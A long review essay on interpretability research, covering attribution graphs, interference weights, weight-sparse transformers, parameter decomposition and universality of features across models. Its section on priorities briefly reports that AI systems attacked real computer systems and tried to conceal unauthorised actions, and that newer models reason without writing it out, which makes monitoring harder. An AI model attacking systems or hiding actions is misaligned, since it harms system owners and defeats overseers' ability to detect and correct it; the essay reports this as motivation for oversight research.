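| Nodes | Usually neurons of the network itself | Learned features of a replacement, plus its errors |
| Connections | Weights | Activations multiplied by weights, summed over routes |
| Scope | Every photograph | One prompt |
| Attention | Absent from the network | Taken from the original and left unexplained |

A closer precedent for the graph, from the same series, is the check on whether neuron 3b:379 detected clocks. Each contribution listed there was an activation times a weight, which is also the formula for an edge in the graph. Attribution of this kind provides most of the account of Haiku, whereas in InceptionV1 it was a check on one neuron and the general account came from the weights.

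The change makes the findings less general. Someone who knows the weights of the curve circuit can predict how it will respond to a new photograph. The Dallas graph supports a claim about only one sentence, and the Oakland graph had to be made separately, even though the two turned out to be analogous. Researchers can compare graphs across many prompts, but feature splitting makes this harder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

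Ameisen and colleagues note that the same procedure could use MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, an option researchers took up again in 2026. That would remove one difference from the table, but the graph would still apply to only one prompt.

### Interference weights

A transcoder also has virtual weights, which directly connect features at the same position and are the same for every input. They seem to be the natural successor to the grids of 2020.

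Virtual weights proved hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that the team describes as preliminary, Olah and colleagues argue that superposition makes this unavoidable. If features share dimensions, the weights between them must too.

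The pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition* illustrates the problem. The network's task is to copy each of the five features to its own output. With enough space, each feature would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the other four. In the pentagon, the weights from feature 1 are

(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

A researcher who knew all five features perfectly would still see feature 1 exciting two outputs and strongly inhibiting two others. These four connections are interference weights, a by-product of the lack of space, and they don't help the network copy features.

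Ignoring small weights doesn't solve this, because interference weights can be larger than useful ones. Olah and colleagues think this happened in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the base64 feature's real and spurious effects on the output overlap in size. A clear later example is "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose largest direct weight is to "utions".

One way to tell useful weights from interference weights is to compare models trained from different random starts. When Olah and colleagues trained two toy models this way, the useful weights were positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Another way is to remove a weight and see whether the loss rises. Neither is practical for a transcoder with 30 million features, which has hundreds of trillions of possible feature pairs.

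Attribution graphs avoid most of the problem because they contain only features that are active on the prompt. Two features that never occur together can have a large virtual weight, but no graph will show an edge between them. According to Olah and colleagues, this was the team's main reason for studying attribution graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to bring the same information into the general weights. They multiplied the virtual weight from feature i to feature j by

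E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over a large body of text. Suppose feature j has an activation of 1 on ten tokens out of a thousand. An earlier feature with a weight of 2 that is inactive on all ten gets a score of 0. One with a weight of only 0.5, but an activation of 4 on each of the ten, gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. Ranked this way, many more of the game feature's connections made sense.

The correction can also discard real connections. If one feature reliably prevents another from firing, the two never occur together and the score is 0, although the inhibition may be essential. The curve circuit depended on this kind of inhibition. The opposite error occurs when a tiny weight gets a high score because the features it connects often fire together.

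General weights were easier to interpret within a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another finds its last digit. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from a feature that detects a 6 added to a 9, and from other pairs of digits, such as 7 and 8. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong.

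Most of these connections were interpretable, and they apply to addition generally, not to one sum. This is the closest that work on Haiku came to the readable weights of InceptionV1. But addition was an unusually favourable subject, because the team could plot each feature's activation for every possible pair of numbers. The plots revealed errors in the labels the team had given features after reading ordinary examples. For instance, the team had mistaken the detector for 6 + 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5.

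Olah and colleagues suspect that alignment research can ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. They think the answer may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole model in terms of its weights.

### Counting characters on a curve

Even when the features are clear, a graph can divide one mechanism into many pieces. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. It learned to do this for every width they tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

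Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active at once. They compare these features to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an equivariant family that divides up the possible orientations in a similar way. The resemblance is not exact, because the features for higher counts cover wider ranges.

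The same information can be described more simply. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve. Each point on the curve stands for a count, and the ten features mark places along it. A curve or surface of related representations like this is called a feature manifold. When the researchers replaced the model's position on the curve with the average for a different count, the model changed its decision about breaking the line.

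The shape matters because an attention head has to compare the count with the line width. If the model stored each as a single number, the attention score would be proportional to their product, because the score is bilinear. A count of 45 would score 45 × 50 = 2,250 in a line of 50 characters and 45 × 80 = 3,600 in a line of 80, although the second line has far more room left.

Now suppose the model places both on a circle, with two degrees for each character. These numbers are invented. If the head's query-key matrix turns the count forward by ten degrees, the score for count i and width k is

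cos(2k° − 2i° − 10°)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters remain, whatever the line width. With 30 characters left, it is cos 50°, or 0.64. Haiku's heads similarly rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, so they attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head is imprecise, since the score in the example is still 0.98 with ten characters left. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets to get a more precise estimate.

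An attribution graph shows this as edges between particular features. On one prompt the relevant features might be "35–50 characters so far" and "previous line 40–60 characters", while a prompt with longer lines would involve different features. The two graphs would therefore have different nodes performing the same rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

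Gurnee and colleagues still relied on features to find the mechanism, having made little progress without them. The graph identified the relevant features, but it held attention fixed, so they needed a further calculation to explain where the heads attended. An attention score depends on a query and a key, so they assigned parts of each score to pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. This led them to the heads that compare count and width. They developed the geometric description afterwards, and it took considerable work even for a quantity as simple as a count.

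The curve also connects Haiku to InceptionV1. When a model represents many positions in a few dimensions, the curve ripples, so that distant positions become slightly similar again. Olah had predicted such ripples, and Gorton found them in InceptionV1's curve detectors.

It isn't clear how widely this applies. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three Gemma and Qwen models, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size. They found such curves where the model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, its representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent.

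### Anthropic's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering before Anthropic did. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others on the team announced in a post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that they would try to solve problems directly relevant to the safe development of advanced AI.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

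The Jacobian lens, a newer tool that Anthropic refined in October 2026, takes a different approach. It uses a single linear map for each layer to show researchers which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, and it does not require a complete list of features or the connections between them.

Lindsey's reasons for the change include a growing need to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it in training and deployment, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Monitoring is also becoming harder. Developers rely heavily on what models write, including their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes inspecting activations directly more urgent.

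Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic's team has spent much of its recent effort finding out why. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. An investigator can work that out for a single episode without knowing what the model would do on every other input.

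## Training transformers whose weights can be read

The general weights between Haiku's features were hard to interpret because useful connections were mixed with interference weights. To try to stop interference weights from forming, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is not zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Anthropic's earlier softmax linear unit was also designed to make a model easier to read, but it acted on the neurons' activations and did not limit the number of connections.

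### Forcing weights to zero

The models learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough.

Weight sparsity discourages spreading a concept over many coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron needs ten nonzero weights to use a concept that occupies ten coordinates, but only one if the concept occupies a single coordinate. Sparsity therefore gives the stream the privileged basis it normally lacks. A neuron with input weights (2, 0) would need weights of (1.41, 1.41) to read the same information after a 45-degree rotation of the stream, which doubles its number of connections.

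To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. They attached a switch to every node. A node can be a neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. They then trained only the switches, to solve each task with as few nodes as possible. The edges of the circuit are the nonzero weights between the nodes that remain.

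They then compared a sparse model and a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. At any given level of performance on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance.

### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It predicts whether a string should end with a double or a single quotation mark, based on whether the opening token was `("` or `('`.

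Two neurons in the first MLP layer start the process. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe one as firing on double quotation marks and the other on single ones. The layer's output goes to two coordinates of the residual stream. Coordinate 985 detects a quotation mark of either kind, and coordinate 460 records which kind it was. With invented weights of 1 and −1, the arithmetic is:

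| Token | Double-quote neuron | Single-quote neuron | Coordinate 985 (sum) | Coordinate 460 (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Later in the model, an attention head uses coordinate 985 as its key and coordinate 460 as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so from the end of the string it attends to tokens where coordinate 985 is high. Suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The attention on the opening mark is then exp(6) / (exp(6) + 9), or 0.978, and the head outputs 0.978 for a double mark and −0.978 for a single one. The circuit's last weight makes the model predict a double closing mark if the output is positive and a single one if it is negative.

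Gao and colleagues used ordinary code to check the claim about the constant query. Replacing the query with a constant raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did. They also counted all 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these, so they thought someone could have found the circuit from the weights without knowing the task in advance.

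The circuits group read InceptionV1 in a similar way, as understandable parts joined by fixed weights. Unlike a neuron in InceptionV1, coordinate 460 can be negative, so the sign of a weight from it does not by itself show whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

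An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it falls as the text gets longer. A nested list with 2 open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length has an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, below that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

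These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the long lists also fooled the full model. But this circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out components with another 1,217. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, including this one. They chose circuits that seemed simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

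### Circuits that pruning can invent

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. These circuits looked interpretable, but some did not match what the full model was doing.

In one test, Drori asked for a circuit that predicts "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, where an ordinary model would predict "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The nonsensical task needed a larger circuit than the sensible version, which took about 10 nodes, but pruning should not have found any circuit for it.

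Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun matches the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun, a rule that always fails when both people have the same gender. In same-gender cases, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none. Circuits pruned from different random starts behaved very differently.

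Drori blames the pruning, and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. The results do undermine the use of circuit size as a measure of understanding, which was the basis of the 16-fold comparison. They do not directly refute the string circuit. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful.

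Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested each rule on new text. If the rule is right, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should undo little.

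By this measure, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. These two models differ in many ways, including their training text. A fairer comparison is between two of Drori's models that share the same architecture and training text. The figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

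The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, so they explain less than the circuits group could about a weight between two curve detectors. The rules were also limited to nearby tokens. For one weight in the string circuit, no rule based only on the current token worked, because a quotation mark can open or close a string, but a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens worked well. Some of the other 85% may therefore have a clear purpose that the rules could not express.

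### The cost, and a link to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fastest circuits on a modern graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the extra computation "a terrible cost".

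When the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But the team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) proposes a kind of sparsity that needs less compute, in which the model selects a tiny fraction of its linear neurons at a time.

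Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train leading models their way, so they tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training also rewarded good predictions when a computation started in one model and finished in the other.

They tested this on a four-layer dense model. They changed the coordinate that records the type of quotation mark from double to single in its sparse partner, then translated the change to the dense model through a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line starting with "return" like one starting with "while", had a weaker effect.

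These edits show that the bridge can find a meaningful direction in the dense model's activations. They do not show that the dense model uses the same circuit, because two models can represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways but compute it differently. For now, the readable weights belong to networks trained to have them, whereas InceptionV1 was not trained for that purpose.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

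Parameter decomposition starts from a model already trained in the normal way. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the aim as dividing the model's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, so that the model needs as few components as possible on any one input.

The method that Bushnaq and colleagues developed at Goodfire, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, uses pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Take the matrix

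```
2  1
0  1
```

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) is the sum of a piece that reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 0), and another that reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 1). If the inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the model needs only one piece at a time. Splitting the matrix into its two rows would also give pieces that add up correctly, but an input of (0, 1) would then need both. The weights alone do not determine which split to use, so the decomposition method has to look at the inputs the model receives.

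It also needs a strict test of whether a piece is necessary. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so they look irrelevant, but removing only one shifts it by 5. VPD therefore requires the model's output to stay about the same when any combination of the supposedly unnecessary pieces is removed, and during training it searches for the combinations that change the output most. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested that pruning produces misleadingly small circuits by exploiting this kind of cancellation.

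Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 are needed per token. With all the pieces, the loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With only the necessary ones, it was 2.94, a loss the original had reached after about 12% of its training. So the pieces together reproduce the model almost perfectly, but the selection for each token leaves out a good deal. Longer searches also found combinations of pieces judged unnecessary whose removal severely damaged the output.

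The researcher's choices seem to affect the number of pieces less than they affect the number of features in a dictionary. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly every available feature.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the fewest pieces that could still produce this answer with everything else removed. They found six, which form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other recognises a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. These six pieces alone gave "her" a probability of 90%.

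This account is attractive but badly incomplete. When the researchers restored some of the other pieces in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A search that allowed for such combinations kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 44%. The other pieces probably help suppress wrong answers, among other things, but the researchers did not try to explain them all.

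The larger graph is more trustworthy, but it still falls far short of the curve circuit. It covers one prompt, although 95 of its 150 pieces reappear at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost". Its edges, like those in the graphs of Haiku, measure how much one piece influenced another on that prompt. Nobody could calculate the model's output from them, because they do not describe what the MLP neurons do when several pieces act on them together. VPD divides up the weights of an ordinary network, as the circuits group would have wanted, but does not yet provide general rules for how the pieces interact. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) builds on VPD by linking the pieces to features in the residual stream, which could help show what each piece reads and writes.

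### Editing weights by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also set weights by hand, though on a much smaller scale than Olah had for the curve detectors. They found a piece that is active almost only on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with the one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

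The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did better than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers had also picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them.

Editing by hand may be most useful when combined with training. The small hackathon project *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* fine-tuned the same model by adjusting only selected pieces. Narrowing the selection to a single piece, the only one whose description mentioned German and nothing else, improved the results.

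## The same features and circuits in different models

Weight-sparse training and parameter decomposition both explain one model at a time. Whether their explanations carry over to other models depends on whether the 2020 universality claim holds, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues supported the claim with two families of neurons, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which they had found in the image networks AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen some low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks.

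According to "Zoom In", better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features and show that those features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models. To extend the claim to circuits, researchers would have to find analogous features in several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

### Three versions of the claim

"The same" can mean at least three things. Two models have the same feature if each contains a neuron or direction that responds to the same property of the input. They have the same circuit if they also compute that feature in the same way. They have the same representation up to rotation if a whole layer carries the same information in both, but in different coordinates.

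The last of these can hold even when no neuron in one model matches a neuron in the other. Suppose one model has two neurons, one for cats with activation x and one for cars with activation y. A second model has neurons that output 0.71(x + y) and 0.71(y − x), ignoring any ReLU. If x and y are independent and vary equally, each neuron in the second model has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in the first. Rotating the second model's coordinates by 45 degrees still recovers x and y perfectly.

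Most of the studies below look for units in different models whose activations rise and fall together. This is weaker evidence of a shared feature than it seems, because units that detect importantly different features can also be highly correlated. Olah and colleagues gave the example of detectors for fur texture and dog bodies. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show dogs and another 200 show other furry animals. If one neuron fires on all the dogs and the other on everything with fur, their correlation is 0.90. With 1,000 other furry animals instead of 200, it falls to 0.67, although neither neuron has changed. Finding out which neuron detects which feature requires photographs with only one of the two, such as bears or shaved dogs.

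### A shared circuit in image networks

The Distill article *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gave more than anecdotal evidence that different models learn the same features. These detectors respond to a change from fine to smooth texture, and often fire where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. InceptionV1 has 15 of them in layer mixed3a. The circuits group found counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The counterparts are individual neurons, not combinations chosen to resemble the originals, and each network has a family of them that covers every orientation.

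In InceptionV1, the fine-texture and smooth-texture components that feed these detectors have nearly opposite weights, so where one excites a detector, the other inhibits it. When the group factorised the weights in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, it found the same two components in the same nearly symmetric arrangement.

The group had worried that InceptionV1's bottleneck alone might produce such neat components, but they also appeared in networks without it. The factorisation returns two components for any weights, but they need not represent fine and smooth texture. Finding those two textures across networks is therefore good evidence for a shared circuit, though the evidence covers one feature and mostly one step, and all the networks classify photographs.

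### A parallel in the mouse visual cortex

*Zoom In* suggested a harder test of universality, which was to find a feature in artificial networks that biologists did not know about and then look for it in a brain. Olah and colleagues thought that finding it there would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

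Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in a study designed to answer a different question, namely which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact. They showed mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to create 20 images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at or above 85% of the maximum.

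In the same mice, the neurons responded to these designed images on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image. Images that differed less from the best image, but in random directions, produced only 55% of the response to the designed images.

For many neurons, the 20 images had a common structure. One part of the area the neuron covers could contain any crop of a certain texture, while the other part had to contain a fixed pattern. In 76.5% of neurons, the variable texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes and used the predictive network to predict which image each of 1,200 neurons would respond to most strongly. For 99.1% of them, it was an image with a boundary. The stripes on the two sides differed only in width for 39.2% of the neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both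 for 38.3%.

Ding and colleagues note in their discussion that the mouse neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. However, the mouse neurons require a particular pattern on the coarse side, and many also respond to a change of angle. The team ran the stripe experiment only on the predictive network, which is itself convolutional, so it is weaker evidence about mice than the tests in which they showed images to the animals.

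The study is also not quite the test that *Zoom In* proposed, because nobody had written down in advance what would count as finding the detector. The two groups were not completely separate either. Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the study, had discussed connections to neuroscience with Olah's group, which thanked her in *Zoom In*. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems, but the published abstract leaves this out.

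The comparison covers only features. Ding and colleagues analysed connections between mouse neurons to see whether neurons tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them. They did not check whether the mouse combines fine and smooth texture as InceptionV1 does.

### Induction heads in 34 transformers

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, are the best-known candidate for a universal circuit in language models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured their in-context learning, defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

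In models with at least two layers, this advantage grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms, so an advantage of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times higher late in the text. The advantage then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in models of very different sizes.

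Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to leave a bump in the model's overall loss curve. It also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and after the change the models were worse at predicting "Potter", as you would expect from models that copy what followed a word earlier.

One-layer models showed none of this, because they have no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues turned this into an experiment by altering the keys so that each head could mix a position's key with that of the position before:

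new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change gives each head information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models with this change should acquire in-context learning if induction heads drive it, and they did. Deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

Switching off the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this experiment on the largest models, and for some of those they had only 15 snapshots from the whole of training. They acknowledge that something else, such as the model learning to combine layers in general, might have caused both the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning.

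Induction heads have been found in many more models than were ever examined for high-low frequency detectors, but the evidence that they share a mechanism is weaker. Heads with different weights can pass the behavioural test that Olsson and colleagues used to identify induction heads. The altered keys and the earlier analysis of weights support a common circuit in the small models, but for the large ones the study shows that a component with the same behaviour appears at the same stage of training.

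### Neurons shared between GPT-2 models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Universality should be easiest to find between models this similar. If few of their neurons match, there is little reason to expect more matches between models that also differ in other ways.

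They ran the models on 100 million tokens. For every neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match may look good by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models, which amounts to an approximate rotation. They subtracted the second result from the first and averaged over the four models:

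excess correlation = average of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixed neurons)

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" calls a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold the paper admits has no principled basis. Excess correlation is the average correlation between a neuron and its best matches in other models, minus the same average for a baseline of randomly mixed neurons. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 passes if the mixed neurons average 0.2, but fails if they average 0.4.

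In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met the criterion for universality. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT2-small. These neurons usually had clear meanings. Some fired on a single word, others on the token after a comma, and others on medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter alone and more weakly to tokens beginning with it.

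The subtraction makes this a test of individual neurons. If two models carry the same information but spread it differently over their neurons, the real neurons will match no better than the mixed ones, and the excess will be near zero. Features could therefore be widely shared despite the low percentages, as long as most of them don't line up with neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took the result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

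Some regularities also appeared in the weights. From about halfway through GPT2-medium, more and more neurons raise the probability of a related group of tokens, such as years. Close to the output, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that lower the probability of such a group. The pattern was consistent across the five models, and largely the same in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It shows that different models divide up the work across their layers in a similar way, which is a less specific similarity than having particular neurons or circuits in common.

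A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five models during training. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and switching them off significantly raised the loss. This shows that the models use these neurons, but not that matched neurons have the same effect in every model.

Models can also end up alike after developing differently. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal structure of a small language model trained from four random starts. The overall shape of the maps was very similar, but one prominent part, called the spacing fin, formed through a different sequence of steps in two of the four runs.

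### Matching learned features

If most features are spread over several neurons, comparing learned features across models should reveal more overlap than comparing neurons. Bricken and colleagues matched features, including the one for Arabic script, between two one-layer transformers with different random starts. They concluded that features "have some existence beyond individual models", but took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

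Such a comparison involves two dictionaries as well as two models, and dictionaries can differ even when the model is the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose found that identically trained autoencoders learn different features, and that Leask and colleagues found no standard set of units when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. If a feature appears to have no counterpart in a second model, that model's autoencoder may have missed it.

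*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different text, and counted two features as an exclusive match only if each resembled the other and nothing else. By this rule, 25–57% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation. Common features were more likely than rare ones to persist when the size of the dictionary changed.

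To compare different families of models, researchers must account for layers with different widths and unrelated coordinates. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to translate each model's activations into a shared space and back. It then trains a single sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on translated activations from four models, without any information about which model each came from. The autoencoder keeps the 32 most active features for each input.

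For the same text, the active features of any two models had an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61, measured as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. With 32 active features each, an overlap of 0.6 means that two models share 24. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo, an open model whose activations were not used to train the autoencoder. One feature responded to numbers such as "three" in all the models, and another to words for nationalities.

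This is the broadest of these comparisons, and it comes closest to testing for the same representation up to a change of coordinates. The strength of its evidence depends on how flexible the adapters are. A rotation can only reveal existing agreement, but a flexible adapter trained to make models agree could create some of it. The autoencoder was not trained on OLMo, but OLMo still needed its own adapter. The evidence for overlap is correlated activity on ordinary text, which cannot distinguish a feature for nationalities from one for something that usually accompanies them, or show whether the models compute their shared features in the same way.

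Studies of vision networks had already reached mixed conclusions about how similar whole representations are across networks. Gurnee and colleagues cite work in which networks learned the same low-dimensional spaces but different directions within them. In other work, researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a linear map and lost little accuracy. Another study found very low similarity between networks that differed only in their starting weights.

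### From a vision network to a language model

None of these comparisons is between InceptionV1 and a transformer that processes text. The nearest case is CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, which has an image network and a text network trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar outputs. Goh and colleagues, several of them from the circuits group, examined a convolutional version of the image network in the Distill article *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021).

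Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP's late layers that respond to a subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, and pictures of the word "spider". They compared these neurons to cells in the human brain that respond to both photographs of a famous person and the person's written name. Because such neurons respond to written words as well as objects, CLIP can classify an apple as an iPod if someone sticks a handwritten "iPod" label on it.

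These neurons show that a convolutional network can represent a subject more abstractly than as a set of shapes and textures. But they are all in CLIP's image network, which receives the word "spider" as pixels. CLIP was also trained to match pictures with captions, so any agreement between its image and text networks is partly a result of that training. Universality would require networks to develop the same features without being trained to agree.

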